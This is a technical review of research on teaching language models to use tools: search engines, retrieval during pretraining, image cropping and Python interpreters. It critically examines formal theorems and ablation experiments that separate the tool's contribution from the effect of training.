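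To correct these habits, Li and colleagues inserted hints at the right places in 30 worked solutions and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them. The training made tool use more efficient, with about 30% fewer tokens used on competition problems, but it didn't make the answers noticeably better. The trained model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 77.8%, compared with 77.5% for the original model without tools.

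The model also has to learn to write search queries. A question may require one search to find a film's director and another to find where that person was born, so the second query depends on the first result. Jin and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, but the model still learned to search more often. Its attempts became shorter over the first 100 training steps as it dropped unnecessary words, then longer as it made more searches.

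Reading a result includes noticing when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues found that a program that failed to run could still help, because the error led the model to reconsider, while a program that ran with faulty logic could do more harm. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results and revised failed attempts, and that training on examples of this behaviour raised accuracy in two of three models. Li and colleagues' effort to stop needless checking is compatible with this, because they discouraged the model from redoing Python's arithmetic but left it free to check whether the program was the right one.

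Jin and colleagues' comparisons give some idea of how much a model gains from learning to search. All the results below use instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 as the starting models, and every setup with search uses the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Setup | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| No search and no further training | 0.181 | 0.134 |
| Prompted to search, with no further training | 0.206 | 0.255 |
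| Harness supplies passages, with no further training | 0.304 | 0.270 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.271 | 0.224 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 0.385 | 0.325 |

Before training, the 7B model gained little from being able to run its own searches. It did much better when the harness ran one search and put the passages in the prompt. The 3B model did almost equally well with either method.

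Training without search improved the 7B model's score by 0.090, and supplying passages without training improved it by 0.123. Added together, those gains would bring the score to 0.394, slightly above the 0.385 the model reached by learning to search. The "41%" improvement that Jin and colleagues report compares the untrained model using supplied passages with their best trained model, which started from weights without instruction tuning and scored 0.431. Much of that improvement may come from training on similar questions. Their baselines don't include a model trained to answer from passages supplied by the harness, which would have been a closer comparison.

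### Retrieval before, during and after training

Search-R1 adds retrieval after pretraining, when the model has already learned a great deal. Developers can also build retrieval into pretraining or add it only when they deploy the model.

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, took the first of these routes. Their model learned by filling in missing words, and before each prediction a second network, the retriever, looked for helpful passages in Wikipedia. If x is the text with a gap, y is the missing text and z is a passage, then

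p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z, x) p(z | x)

The retriever computes p(z | x), the probability of choosing each passage. It turns the text and the passage into vectors, and a larger inner product between them means a higher probability. The language model computes p(y | z, x), the probability of the right words given that passage. Multiplying the two probabilities for each passage and adding up the results gives the overall probability of the right words. Wikipedia was split into just over 13 million passages, so in pretraining Guu and colleagues summed over only eight likely candidates, always including an empty document for gaps that needed no lookup.

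Ordinary gradient training can improve both networks through this sum. It changes a passage's relevance score in proportion to

r(z) = [p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] p(z | x)

which is positive if the passage makes the right words more likely than the retriever's choices do on average. In one example, the missing word was "Fermat", in a sentence explaining that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT, a model without retrieval, gave the word a probability of about 10^−14. REALM gave it a probability of 1.0 with a passage about another Fermat prime, and 0.129 across all eight candidates. The bracket then comes to about 6.8, so training would strongly favour that passage.

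REALM, with 330 million parameters, correctly answered 40.4% of a set of real Google queries, compared with 34.5% for T5, which had 11 billion parameters and no retrieval. But each change to REALM's retriever made the stored passage vectors out of date, so the system had to rebuild them about every 500 training steps. When Guu and colleagues rebuilt them 30 times less often, accuracy on their development questions fell from 38.2% to 28.7%.

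RETRO, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, applied retrieval to a much larger collection. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) credits RETRO with showing that a large external store can help as much as making the model larger. *More Room for Language* (Samuel, Charpentier and Wold, 2024) cites later work that traced part of RETRO's reported performance to overlap between the words in its store and those in the test data.

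REALM retrieves passages for every input, so the model never has to decide whether to search. In Search-R1, the model makes that decision as part of its output. Gradients can pass through REALM's sum over retrieved passages but not through a search engine, so Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 with reinforcement learning. The model in *MaskSearch* (2025) fills in missing text, as REALM's does, but writes search calls to find what it needs, as Search-R1's does.

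Developers who add search only at deployment usually have the harness look up the question and put the best passages in the prompt. The results never change the model's weights. Singh and colleagues tested this setup on models of up to 3 billion parameters that they had pretrained without retrieval. They drew passages either from new documents or from documents the model had already seen in pretraining. The familiar documents helped 72–92% as much as the new ones. Most of the gain therefore came from making old material available again, so an improvement with search is weak evidence that the answer was missing from the training data.

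### Why a model trained with an index may remember less

A system retrieves text from a searchable store called an index. If a retrieved passage contains the missing word, the model can predict the word by reading the passage. Its loss is then close to zero, so training does little to store the fact in the weights. In the REALM example, the loss is about 32 when "Fermat" has a probability of 10^−14 and zero when the probability is 1.0.

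Leaving some facts in a search index could be useful because it would free some of a model's limited capacity for other things. *KARLA* (2026) cites estimates that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and notes that models remember rare subjects unevenly. By that estimate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold about 25 megabytes of facts.

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) used a mask to encourage this. It added database lookups to about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and excluded the returned values from the loss. Where an article gives Napoleon's date of birth, the model is trained to write the lookup but not directly trained to produce the date. When writing biographies, a 382-million-parameter model trained this way got 31.9% of its claims right, against 14.0%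 for a model trained on the same text without lookups. The first model had the database during this test, so the results show that the lookups worked, but not how much each model had stored in its weights.

Samuel and colleagues tested the stored knowledge directly. They pretrained pairs of models to fill in missing words, giving one model in each pair a paraphrase of the complete passage to simulate perfect retrieval. They then tested all the models without paraphrases. On facts drawn from Wikipedia, the largest model trained with paraphrases scored 41.5, while its partner scored 53.6. The model trained with paraphrases was slightly better on several grammar tests but worse at predicting words that depended on a long passage, scoring 37.5% against its partner's 46.0%.

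Replacing half of the paraphrases with unrelated text during training improved the model's recall of the Wikipedia facts, raising its score to 49.1. This fits the explanation that a model stores less when its input reliably contains the answer.

The language model had come to depend on a signal from the part that read the paraphrase, so it performed poorly when Samuel and colleagues removed retrieval by simply cutting the connection between them. They replaced the connection with a small layer and trained only that layer before testing. Without this repair, the test would have mixed the damage from the missing connection with the effect of weaker memory.

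These models had at most 98 million parameters and trained on about 400 million words, with retrieval throughout pretraining. Search-R1 began with a model that had already learned many facts without a search engine, and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning don't necessarily erase them. The evidence that retrieval weakens memory is therefore much more direct for REALM's kind of training than for search learned after pretraining. Experiments that remove a tool after reinforcement learning can test whether search learned later has the same effect.

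### Thinking with images

Models can also learn to use tools on the images they receive. OpenAI presented o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 as its first models to do this while reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), the models could crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture. OpenAI has since removed o3 from ChatGPT, but other developers have adopted the method.

Cropping helps because it can avoid the shrinking described earlier. With a limit of 1,536 patches, a picture of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks to about 44% of its original width and height, so a letter 20 pixels high ends up less than 9 pixels high. If the harness instead cuts a region of 960 by 540 pixels from the original, the region fits within the limit at full size. The letter stays 20 pixels high, and the model gets detail that was missing from its first view of the picture.

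OpenAI did not disclose how o3 worked. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a similar ability. The model looks at the picture, reasons in text and writes the coordinates of a rectangle. An outside function cuts out that region and adds it to the context. The model can repeat this up to six times before answering. Training excludes the returned image tokens from the loss, as it does with search results.

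At first, the model seldom zoomed in, and it often chose the wrong region. Zheng and colleagues therefore favoured training questions that it got wrong from the whole picture but right when shown the correct crop. They also gave it a bonus for using the tool, but only if the final answer was correct:

R = R_acc + R_format + 1[R_acc > 0] · R_tool

R_acc rewards a correct answer and R_format penalises badly formed output. R_tool is the bonus, and the term before it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model zoomed often for a period before becoming more selective. Because the bonus rewards zooming even on questions the model could have answered without it, frequent tool calls don't prove that the model needed a closer look.

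Google announced a similar feature for Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026. In *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, Doshi (2026) writes that the model is "trained to implicitly zoom when detecting fine-grained details." The model zooms by writing Python code that crops the image, and the harness adds the crop to the context. But Doshi says the model still usually needs an explicit instruction to rotate an image or do calculations from it.

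Gemini's code interpreter is also more general than the cropping function in DeepEyes. It can enlarge a label, draw boxes around objects to count them, or calculate with numbers from a table. If scores improve when code execution is switched on, the gain may therefore come from clearer images or from more reliable arithmetic. Evaluators can't tell which by comparing scores with and without the tool unless they also check what the code did.

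OpenAI says that o3's image abilities "come natively, without relying on separate specialized models." Zheng and colleagues also describe zooming as native to DeepEyes. In both cases, an ordinary program changes the image. "Native" means that the model itself selects the operation and interprets the result, without a second vision model to find the important region. In a test without tools, the model may still be able to locate that region, but it can't get the enlarged view, so an ability that is native in this sense can disappear.

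### Learning the habits of one harness

The training harness determines how the model calls a tool, how it receives the results and what stays in the context. If those details stay the same throughout training, the model can come to depend on them.

A model trained to search using one call format may be unable to search in a test harness that uses another. Jin and colleagues used one prompt template for training and testing, with fixed markers around the reasoning, the search query and the answer. Their harness ran a search only when the model's output contained the closing search marker. A harness that accepts only structured function calls would treat the same output as ordinary text and run no search, even if the query was good.

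Small differences in where a call ends also matter. Bai and colleagues describe harnesses that run code only when the model writes a particular stopping marker after the program. If the model finishes the program but continues explaining, the harness may miss the call or pass extra text to the interpreter. Bai and colleagues instead ran any complete, correctly marked block of code, and argue that this made training more stable. They also changed several other parts of the training at the same time, so their overall results don't show how much this change contributed.

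A model may also learn how its tools behave between calls. Li and colleagues kept the Python session open, so a later program could use variables from an earlier one. The later program would fail in a harness that starts a new session for every call, because those variables would no longer exist. Limits on the number of calls could have a similar effect. Bai and colleagues allowed two rounds of tool use early in training and four later on. A model trained under that limit has had no practice at tasks that need dozens of calls.

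The harness also controls how much of its earlier reasoning a model can see. With retained reasoning, the private reasoning from one step stays in the context for the next. In Bai and colleagues' formula, h_{t+1} contains all of h_t, and Jin and colleagues' loop also keeps the full record. If a later harness keeps the calls and results but deletes the reasoning, the model receives a kind of history it did not see in training. It may repeat a call or have to work out again why it made one.

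On long tasks, the history eventually exceeds the context window. Compaction replaces it with a shorter state, such as a summary written by the model, from which the model continues. Zheng and colleagues capped each response at 20,480 tokens, and their training loop kept adding to a single history. Such training gives a model no practice at choosing what to carry forward or at resuming from a summary. A developer could add that practice by including compaction in training episodes. The summary would then count as the model's own output, and success on the task would reinforce summaries that kept the right details. The skill might still depend on the form of the summary, so it might not transfer to a harness that, for example, deletes old tool results instead.

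Developers' announcements also show that behaviour and scores depend on the setup, even for models described as having native abilities. OpenAI revised o3's results on three image benchmarks because its original evaluation had not included a change to the system prompt. Doshi says developers must switch on code execution before Gemini can inspect images with Python, and gives an example prompt with an explicit instruction to zoom in. These statements don't reveal which prompts or call formats the developers used in training. Measuring how much a mismatch between the training setup and the setup in use lowers performance requires testing the same weights in different harnesses.

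## Formal results on what a code interpreter adds

Experiments with tools cover only particular models and problems, so Lin and Xu (August 2025) looked for a general proof that a model with a code interpreter can do things that the same model cannot do in text. They offer two theorems and an experiment. One theorem concerns outputs that a text-only model has almost no chance of producing, and the other concerns calculations too long to write out. Both theorems build on a claim in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) about the limits of reinforcement learning in text.

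### What training in text can reach

Let q(y | x) be the probability that a model produces the complete output y in response to question x before reinforcement learning, and let π(y | x) be the same probability afterwards. The support of a model is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues count only correct outputs, while Lin and Xu count all of them. The claim is that training cannot add anything to the support:

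supp(π) ⊆ supp(q)

The proof goes one training step at a time. Training starts from the base model, so at first π equals q. The model learns only from outputs it samples. It never samples an output with probability zero, so that output never earns a reward and its probability is still zero after the step. The same holds for every later step.

This theorem places almost no limit on real models. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero, so every possible text is in the support of every model, as Wu and colleagues concede. The proof also assumes that training on one output leaves unsampled outputs unchanged. In a neural network, all outputs depend on the same weights, so learning a method on one problem can make a solution to another more likely.

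Wu and colleagues therefore replace zero with a small threshold, ε, for instance one in ten thousand. The empirical support at ε is the set of outputs with a probability above ε, and training will rarely come across anything below it. Applied to whole outputs, though, this definition excludes almost everything. One of their base models writes about 10,400 tokens per mathematics answer, with an average entropy (a measure of how uncertain each choice of token is) of 0.44. A typical complete answer then has a probability of roughly 10^−2000. What matters in practice is s, the total probability of all the correct outputs to a question. Researchers estimate it from repeated attempts, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct:

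pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training penalises the model for moving away from the base model, the ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) · e^{βR(x, y)}

where R is the reward and β grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose the base model is right 1% of the time and e^β is 99. Correct outputs then have a combined weight of 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, the same as the wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. But a solution that was twice as likely as another correct solution is still twice as likely. In this sense training only reweights what the base model could already produce.

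To see how far real training follows this pattern, Wu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version trained further with ProRL, a long reinforcement learning run. Average single-attempt accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. But with 8,192 attempts per question, the base model did better. On the Minerva benchmark of 272 questions, it solved 195, including all 173 that the trained model solved. Ideal reweighting would never cause such losses, because it raises the probability of every correct output. The losses must come from how training works in practice. It uses a limited number of samples, and an update for one output can change the probability of others.

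The exceptions include a puzzle about colouring a graph with 20 vertices, on which the base model scored 0% with one attempt and the trained model 88%. The base model reached 90%, but only with 4,096 attempts. Reweighting had turned a very rare success into a reliable one, which most users would call a new ability. On another task, Boxnet, the trained model was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, with 49% against the base model's 35%.

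With a large k, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would find the right answer about 23% of the time with 256 attempts, and almost always with 8,192.

### The random-oracle proof

Lin and Xu compare a text-only model, with distribution q_text, and a pair consisting of the same model and a tool, with distribution p_TIR. (TIR stands for tool-integrated reasoning, the loop of calls and results described earlier.) They claim that for some threshold ε and some family of problems

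supp_ε(q_text) ⊂ supp_ε(p_TIR)

with at least one output that belongs only to the right-hand side.

Their example uses a random oracle, an imaginary device from cryptography. For each new input, it returns a random string of m bits, and it returns the same string whenever that input is repeated. The problem is to report the oracle's string for a given input. Because the string follows no rule, reasoning cannot produce it.

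1. A model connected to the oracle writes the call, reads the string and copies it into its answer. Suppose it gets all of this right in half of its attempts.
2. Without the oracle, the same model could write exactly the same text, but it would have to guess the string. There are 2^m equally likely strings, so a guess succeeds with probability 2^−m.
3. The two probabilities of the correct output y* are therefore related by q_text(y* | x) = p_TIR(y* | x) · 2^−m.
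4. For m = 20, a guess succeeds about once in a million tries, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. The text-only model then produces the whole output about once in two million attempts.
5. Put the threshold at one in ten thousand. The output is in the empirical support of the pair and outside that of the text-only model.

Each extra bit halves the text-only model's chances, so the gap can be as wide as one likes.

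This part of the proof is sound, but it depends on information that the model lacks and cannot work out. A Python interpreter does not supply such information. Its output follows from the program and the rules of the language, and a model could in principle work through the same steps in writing. Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealised version of hash functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a published procedure that a person can carry out with pencil and paper.

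The argument fits a search engine better than a code interpreter, because a search engine returns text that may not follow from the question at all. In an appendix, Lin and Xu informally extend the reasoning to search, arguing that a model is less likely to write the retrieved text unaided when that text is less predictable. Predictability depends on the model, so if the model remembers the page from pretraining, search may add little or nothing.

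### A theorem about a pair

The theorem compares a model with and without the oracle, using the same weights, so the whole gain comes from connecting the oracle. The proof is therefore about the model and oracle together, although Lin and Xu write that tools expand "an LLM's capabilities". The proof also doesn't involve training, so it would hold for a model that had never practised with the oracle, provided that the model wrote a working call often enough.

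For the same reason, their conclusion that tools break the limit on reinforcement learning is misleading. The argument about text also applies to a model with an interpreter. Before training, the two together already have some probability of producing each sequence of reasoning, calls and results, and training can reward only the sequences that come up. The tool enlarges the set of possible sequences, and training reweights the sequences within that set.

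The starting set can be much larger. Bai and colleagues report that adding code execution at test time, without further training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.3% with text alone to 40.2%.

Strict expansion also requires that the model with the interpreter keep every solution in the text-only model's empirical support. Lin and Xu argue that it does, because the model can always decline to call the tool and write what the text-only model would have written. That shows each solution keeps a probability above zero, but the theorem requires a probability above ε. Suppose a text solution has a probability of 0.00015 and ε is 0.0001. If the model uses Python in half of its attempts once it is available, the solution's probability falls to 0.000075, which is below ε, so the solution drops out of the empirical support.

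Counting only correct outputs, as Wu and colleagues do, is a simple fix for the oracle problem. For a long enough string, no correct text-only output reaches the threshold, so adding the interpreter can't lose any. The fix doesn't carry over to ordinary problems, because the text-only model solves many of them often.

Training with a tool makes the assumption even harder to defend. Once training has adjusted the weights for Python, the model may no longer reason in text as it did before. Lin and Xu's proof avoids this problem by using identical weights with and without the tool, but the model in their experiment had been trained with the tool.

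### Calculations that don't fit the budget

The budget theorem deals with what an interpreter does in practice, which is to carry out long calculations using few tokens. Lin and Xu fix a budget of B tokens for the prompt, everything the model writes and everything it exchanges with the tool. They group all outputs that carry out the same core algorithm. An algorithm is in the model's feasible support under B if at least one output in its group has a probability above zero and uses at most B tokens.

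The earlier loop over ten million integers takes a few dozen tokens in Python and about 100 million when written out. Under the 16,384-token limit in Lin and Xu's experiment, the written version would stop after about 1,600 integers. Raising the limit would allow more integers, but some longer loop would always exceed it when written out, while the program would still fit.

The theorem as printed puts the problem size and the token budget in the wrong order: "there exists a problem size n_B such that for any token budget B". Read literally, this means that a single problem size is too large for every budget, which is false because the written loop over ten million integers would fit into a budget of 200 million tokens. The proof uses the correct order, fixing the budget first and then choosing a problem too large for it. The theorem therefore does not show that any particular task is permanently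 beyond a text-only model, and a task that needs an interpreter today may fit in a longer context window later.

The prompt counts towards the theorem's budget, so Python saves less when the data are in the prompt. Lin and Xu give the example of solving a large system of linear equations with one library call. But a system with 1,000 unknowns has a million coefficients, and if the prompt has to list them, the task needs a large budget with or without Python. Python makes the saving when the program computes the coefficients from a rule or reads them from a file.

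The definition does not include running time. A short program that tries every subset of 100 objects counts as feasible because it uses few tokens, even though it would run for about 40 trillion years at a billion subsets per second.

Finally, the theorem compares algorithms, and a model can often reach the same answer with a different algorithm. A model can't practically add the integers from 1 to 10,000,000 one at a time in writing, but it can use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to get 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. It needs an interpreter only when no short method exists or it doesn't find one.

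### The experiment with Qwen3-8B

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems while it had access to Python. They went through the problems three times, and the model made eight attempts at each, with a correct final answer as the goal. They then tested it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 30 of AIME 2025, and 512 of the hardest olympiad-level problems in the Omni-MATH collection, with up to 256 attempts at each. The text-only baseline was the original Qwen3-8B.

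| Benchmark | Attempts | Trained with Python and using it | Original model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

The Omni-MATH result is the most persuasive, partly because the final gaps on the AIME tests are only two and three problems. On Omni-MATH, the model with Python solved as many problems in 8 attempts as the text-only model did in 256. Only the model with Python solved 79 of the problems (15.4% of the set), while only the text-only model solved another 9 (1.8%).

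Lin and Xu stress that the curves never cross, whereas models trained only on text tend to fall behind the base model at high k. But 256 attempts may be too few to show whether the curves would cross. On two of the puzzles that Wu and colleagues tested, the base model overtook the trained one only at 128 or 256 attempts. The gap on AIME 2025 also narrowed, from 16.6 points at one attempt to 10 at 256.

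A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. Under Wu and colleagues' confidence bound, 256 failures show with 95% confidence only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. The original model might therefore solve some of the 79 gained problems in a few thousand attempts, and some of the 9 losses may be bad luck.

A more serious problem is that one model in the table had Python and had also been trained with reinforcement learning, while the other had neither. The table therefore can't show how much each contributed.

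Lin and Xu trained a text-only version on the same problems and plot its average accuracy on AIME 2025 during training. They could have used it for the pass@k comparison instead of the original model. Using the original model makes sense if text-only training cannot extend what that model reaches in many attempts, because the original model then sets the ceiling that the tool has to beat. But that limit has exceptions, and the argument is weak for single attempts, where text-only training usually helps a great deal. ProRL, for example, added 11 points to its base model's average without any tool. A good deal of the lead of about 15 points in single-attempt accuracy could come from practice on 10,000 problems.

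Practice may also have helped because the limit of 16,384 tokens applied in both training and testing, so the trained model had learned to finish within it. The original model had not been trained under this limit, and an answer that is cut off usually counts as wrong.

Access to Python probably accounts for a substantial part of the lead, because Bai and colleagues found that adding code at test time improved scores by 12.9 points, though for a different model on other tests. To separate the effect of the tool from the effect of training, researchers have to test the trained weights with the tool switched off and compare them with weights trained in text.

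### Problems that seem to need insight

Python should help with problems that mainly require a long search. To find out whether it also helps with others, Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 to 5 for "algorithmic friendliness". Gemini saw the problem and the idea behind its solution. A 5 meant that a textbook algorithm would solve the problem directly, and a 1 meant that the problem was purely abstract. As expected, the model with Python had the largest advantage on the friendliest problems, but its advantage was still about 9 points at 256 attempts on problems rated 2.5 or lower.

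One of their transcripts shows how reasoning and computation can combine. The question asks how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, allow a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another to be inscribed in a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The model reduced the geometry to a single equation in text, then wrote a program that tested the equation for all 10,000 pairs. The useful step was turning the problem into one that a program could search, so a calculator would not have been enough.

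However, the ratings describe only the solution that the rating model saw. A problem with an abstract solution may also be solvable by trying numbers, and because the benchmark checks only the final answer, a model can succeed this way without the insight that the rated solution requires.

Another of the transcripts seems to be a case of this. The question asks for the largest number λ such that, for any positive coefficients, at least one of two related cubic equations has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model found √3 by setting all the coefficients to 1, then used Python to try a few other cases, each of which gave a larger ratio |b|/|a|. Lin and Xu say the model then turned to rigorous algebraic proof, but the proof is wrong. It assumes that a certain term is positive and concludes that every non-real root of the first equation has a ratio above √3. The term is negative whenever a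 is negative, and a is negative in the model's own example. A counterexample is z³ + 3z² + 3.5z + 1.5 = 0, which has the required form but has roots −1 ± 0.71i, with a ratio of only 0.71. The answer √3 is still correct, so the attempt would pass. The 9-point advantage is good evidence that Python helps a model find answers to such problems, but much weaker evidence that it helps with the abstract reasoning. It also comes from the same confounded comparison as the overall results.

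Lin and Xu also tried to make the model use Python earlier and more often. Adding a bonus for early calls to the reward made training unstable. When every attempt in a group is correct, the attempts differ only in the bonus, so comparing each with the group average penalises about half of them for calling Python late. Adding a capped bonus after that comparison solved the problem. On AIME 2025, accuracy did not measurably change, but the first call moved from about the 4,000th token to the 1,000th, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3.

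## Training experiments that take the tool away

Lin and Xu's comparison couldn't separate the effect of Python from the effect of training. A better design measures the tool gap by testing the trained weights with and without the tool. Ideally, researchers also train a twin, a model that starts from the same weights and practises on the same questions for just as long, but never has the tool. When neither model has the tool, the tool-trained model should do worse than its twin if it learned to leave some steps to the tool, and better if working with the tool taught it something it can use alone.

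### Repaired and spoiled answers

Switching on a tool can repair an answer that was wrong without it, but it can also spoil an answer that was right. Let A_free be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the tool, and A_with the share it answers correctly with it. If r is the share repaired and s the share spoiled, then

A_with = A_free + r − s

and the tool gap, G, is

G = A_with − A_free = r − s

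This holds for any model and tool because it depends only on which answers changed. A gap near zero can mean that the tool changed few answers, or that it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 60 | 68 |
| Repaired when the tool is switched on | 12 | 8 |
| Spoiled when the tool is switched on | 5 | 2 |
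| Correct with the tool | 67 | 74 |
| Tool gap | 7 | 6 |

The score with the tool rises by 7 points because the model's tool-free accuracy rises by 8 points while the tool's contribution falls from 7 points to 6. The change in the score with the tool always equals the change in tool-free accuracy plus the change in the tool's contribution, which here is 8 − 1 = 7. Someone who saw only the score with the tool might mistake the rise for better tool use.

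A shrinking gap doesn't prove that the model has become worse at using the tool. Suppose that before training, the model would get 40 questions wrong without the tool. It calls the tool on 30 of them and gets 12 right. After training, it would get 32 wrong without the tool. It calls the tool on 20 of them and gets 8 right. Its success rate when it calls the tool is 40% both times. The tool corrects fewer answers after training because there are fewer to correct and the model calls it less often.

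### The crop-and-zoom experiment

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, applied this accounting to two open models while they learned to crop and enlarge parts of an image. Qwen3-VL-8B had already been trained with such a tool, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not. Both trained on about 15,000 questions, most of them about high-resolution images, and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. Every 80 updates, up to 1,600, Ma and colleagues tested each model with and without the tool on six benchmarks of fine visual detail. During testing, the models always chose the most likely next token, so that answers would not vary by chance between runs.

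To compare the two sources of improvement, they tracked how far tool-free accuracy and the tool gap had moved from their starting values. They then measured the area between each curve and zero over the whole of training. If those areas are B_free and B_tool, the tool's share is

S = B_tool / (B_free + B_tool)

S was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues conclude that over 70% of the progress comes from intrinsic learning, meaning improvement that appears even without the tool.

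That percentage is easy to misread because the areas count as positive even when the gap shrinks. In the invented example, the final changes alone would give the tool a share of 1/(8 + 1), or 11%, although its contribution fell. Qwen3-VL also improved more without the tool than with it, so its 0.22 measures the decline in the tool's contribution and does not mean that the tool supplied 22% of the gain. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap grew, and the tool accounts for the smaller part of the improvement.

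Ma and colleagues also separated answers that changed after a tool call from answers that changed without one. Answers can change without a call because the prompt has to describe the tool, and the description alone can affect the model. In Qwen2.5-VL, the number of wrong answers corrected through tool calls rose early in training and then levelled off, while the description made fewer and fewer correct answers wrong. In Qwen3-VL, tool calls corrected fewer answers as training went on, but they also made fewer correct answers wrong. In both models, training did more to reduce the tool's harm than to increase the number of corrections.

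Evaluators who disable a tool but leave its description in the prompt can get a different score than if they had removed both. In averages that appear to come from the models before this training, Qwen3-VL scored 53.0% without the tool and 61.2% with it, a gap of 8.2 points. When Ma and colleagues left the description in the prompt but blocked the tool from running, the score fell to 40.0%. An evaluator who removed the tool this way would report a gap of 21.2 points for the same weights. Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.4% without the tool, 42.6% with only the description and 42.2% with a working tool, so at that stage the tool lowered its score.

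Whether the models became better at repairing errors depends on which errors one counts. On questions that a model had failed without the tool before training, its success rate after calling the tool rose substantially, but by then it could answer many of those questions without the tool. On the questions it still failed without the tool, the rate hardly improved. The easier questions drop out of this group as training goes on, so the rate could stay flat even if the model improved somewhat. A fairer test would compare the original and final models' success rates with the tool on the questions that the final model still fails without it.

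A model may also repair an answer with little help from the crop. Ma and colleagues had two doctoral students and Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge whether the tool had helped in the way a person would expect. The judges agreed that the tool had helped in this way in 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 repairs, but in only 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82.

Many of the remaining errors looked avoidable. On three of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL failed 370 questions without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed them with the tool available. It never called the tool in 271 of these cases, and Ma and colleagues judged that it should have done so in 82 of a sample of 100. In the other 99, it cropped the wrong region 52 times and drew the wrong answer from a suitable crop 37 times, and 10 images were still too hard to read after zooming. The tool's small contribution is therefore due more to this way of training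 than to the limits of cropping. Adding a bonus for correct answers that used the tool was not enough to fix this. With the bonus, Qwen2.5-VL used the tool to correct more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones.

The twins had the same training without the tool. On Qwen2.5-VL, the twin's final tool-free accuracy was 0.644 and the tool-trained model's was 0.636. On Qwen3-VL, the figures were 0.678 and 0.681. Both differences are smaller than the average difference between a model and its twin at a single checkpoint, which was almost 0.02. Practice on the questions therefore explains nearly all of the tool-free improvement. This is good evidence that, for cropping at least, testing without the tool did not put the tool-trained models at a disadvantage.

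### What a model can absorb from a tool

Two models with the same average score can still differ on particular questions. Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, therefore looked for individual questions on which training with tools helped a model even after the tools were removed. They taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B basic tool use from examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in four runs with tools and four without. The project's tools read text, turn charts into tables, and find and crop objects.

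The models with tools learned faster and peaked at a task score of 0.76, against 0.72 for the twins, but then declined while the twins kept improving. The tool gap peaked much earlier, at 0.064 after 125 steps, and ended at 0.036. While the score with tools was still rising, the gap could shrink only if tool-free accuracy rose faster. Once the score with tools began to fall, the gap may also have shrunk because the models were using their tools less well.

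A model can never learn to supply some of what a tool provides, because the tool works on the full-size image and the model receives only a shrunken copy. To identify these cases, Cui and colleagues took questions that the model failed alone but answered correctly when given the tool's output. They shrank each image as the model's own software would, enlarged it again, and ran the tool on the degraded copy. If the tool's output still led to the right answer, they called the question computation-bound, because the model had received the necessary detail but had not used it. If the output no longer led to the right answer, they called the question information-bound, because the detail had never reached the model.

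The letter in the earlier example shrank to less than 9 pixels high. If a text-reading program can still read it at that size, the model could in principle learn to as well. If the program can't, training may teach the model to guess the letter from the surrounding words, but not to recognize it in the image.

Cui and colleagues define the internalization rate as the share of these tool-repairable questions that the tool-trained model answers without tools and its twin does not. The rate peaked at about 0.19 and ended at 0.14 on computation-bound questions, but stayed at about 0.02 on information-bound questions. When they raised the image resolution so that the model received the missing detail, the information-bound rate rose almost to the computation-bound level.

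This supports the distinction between missing information and unused information, but 0.14 doesn't isolate what the model learned from training with tools. The rate counts questions that only the tool-trained model solves and ignores those that only the twin solves. Two equally accurate models will still solve somewhat different questions. If each solved a random half, independently of the other, the rate would be 0.25 even if neither had learned anything from a tool. The low rate on information-bound questions can't be used to estimate this chance disagreement, because neither model solves many of them. Subtracting the share that only the twin solves would give the net effect, which could be close to zero, as it was in the averages that Ma and colleagues reported.

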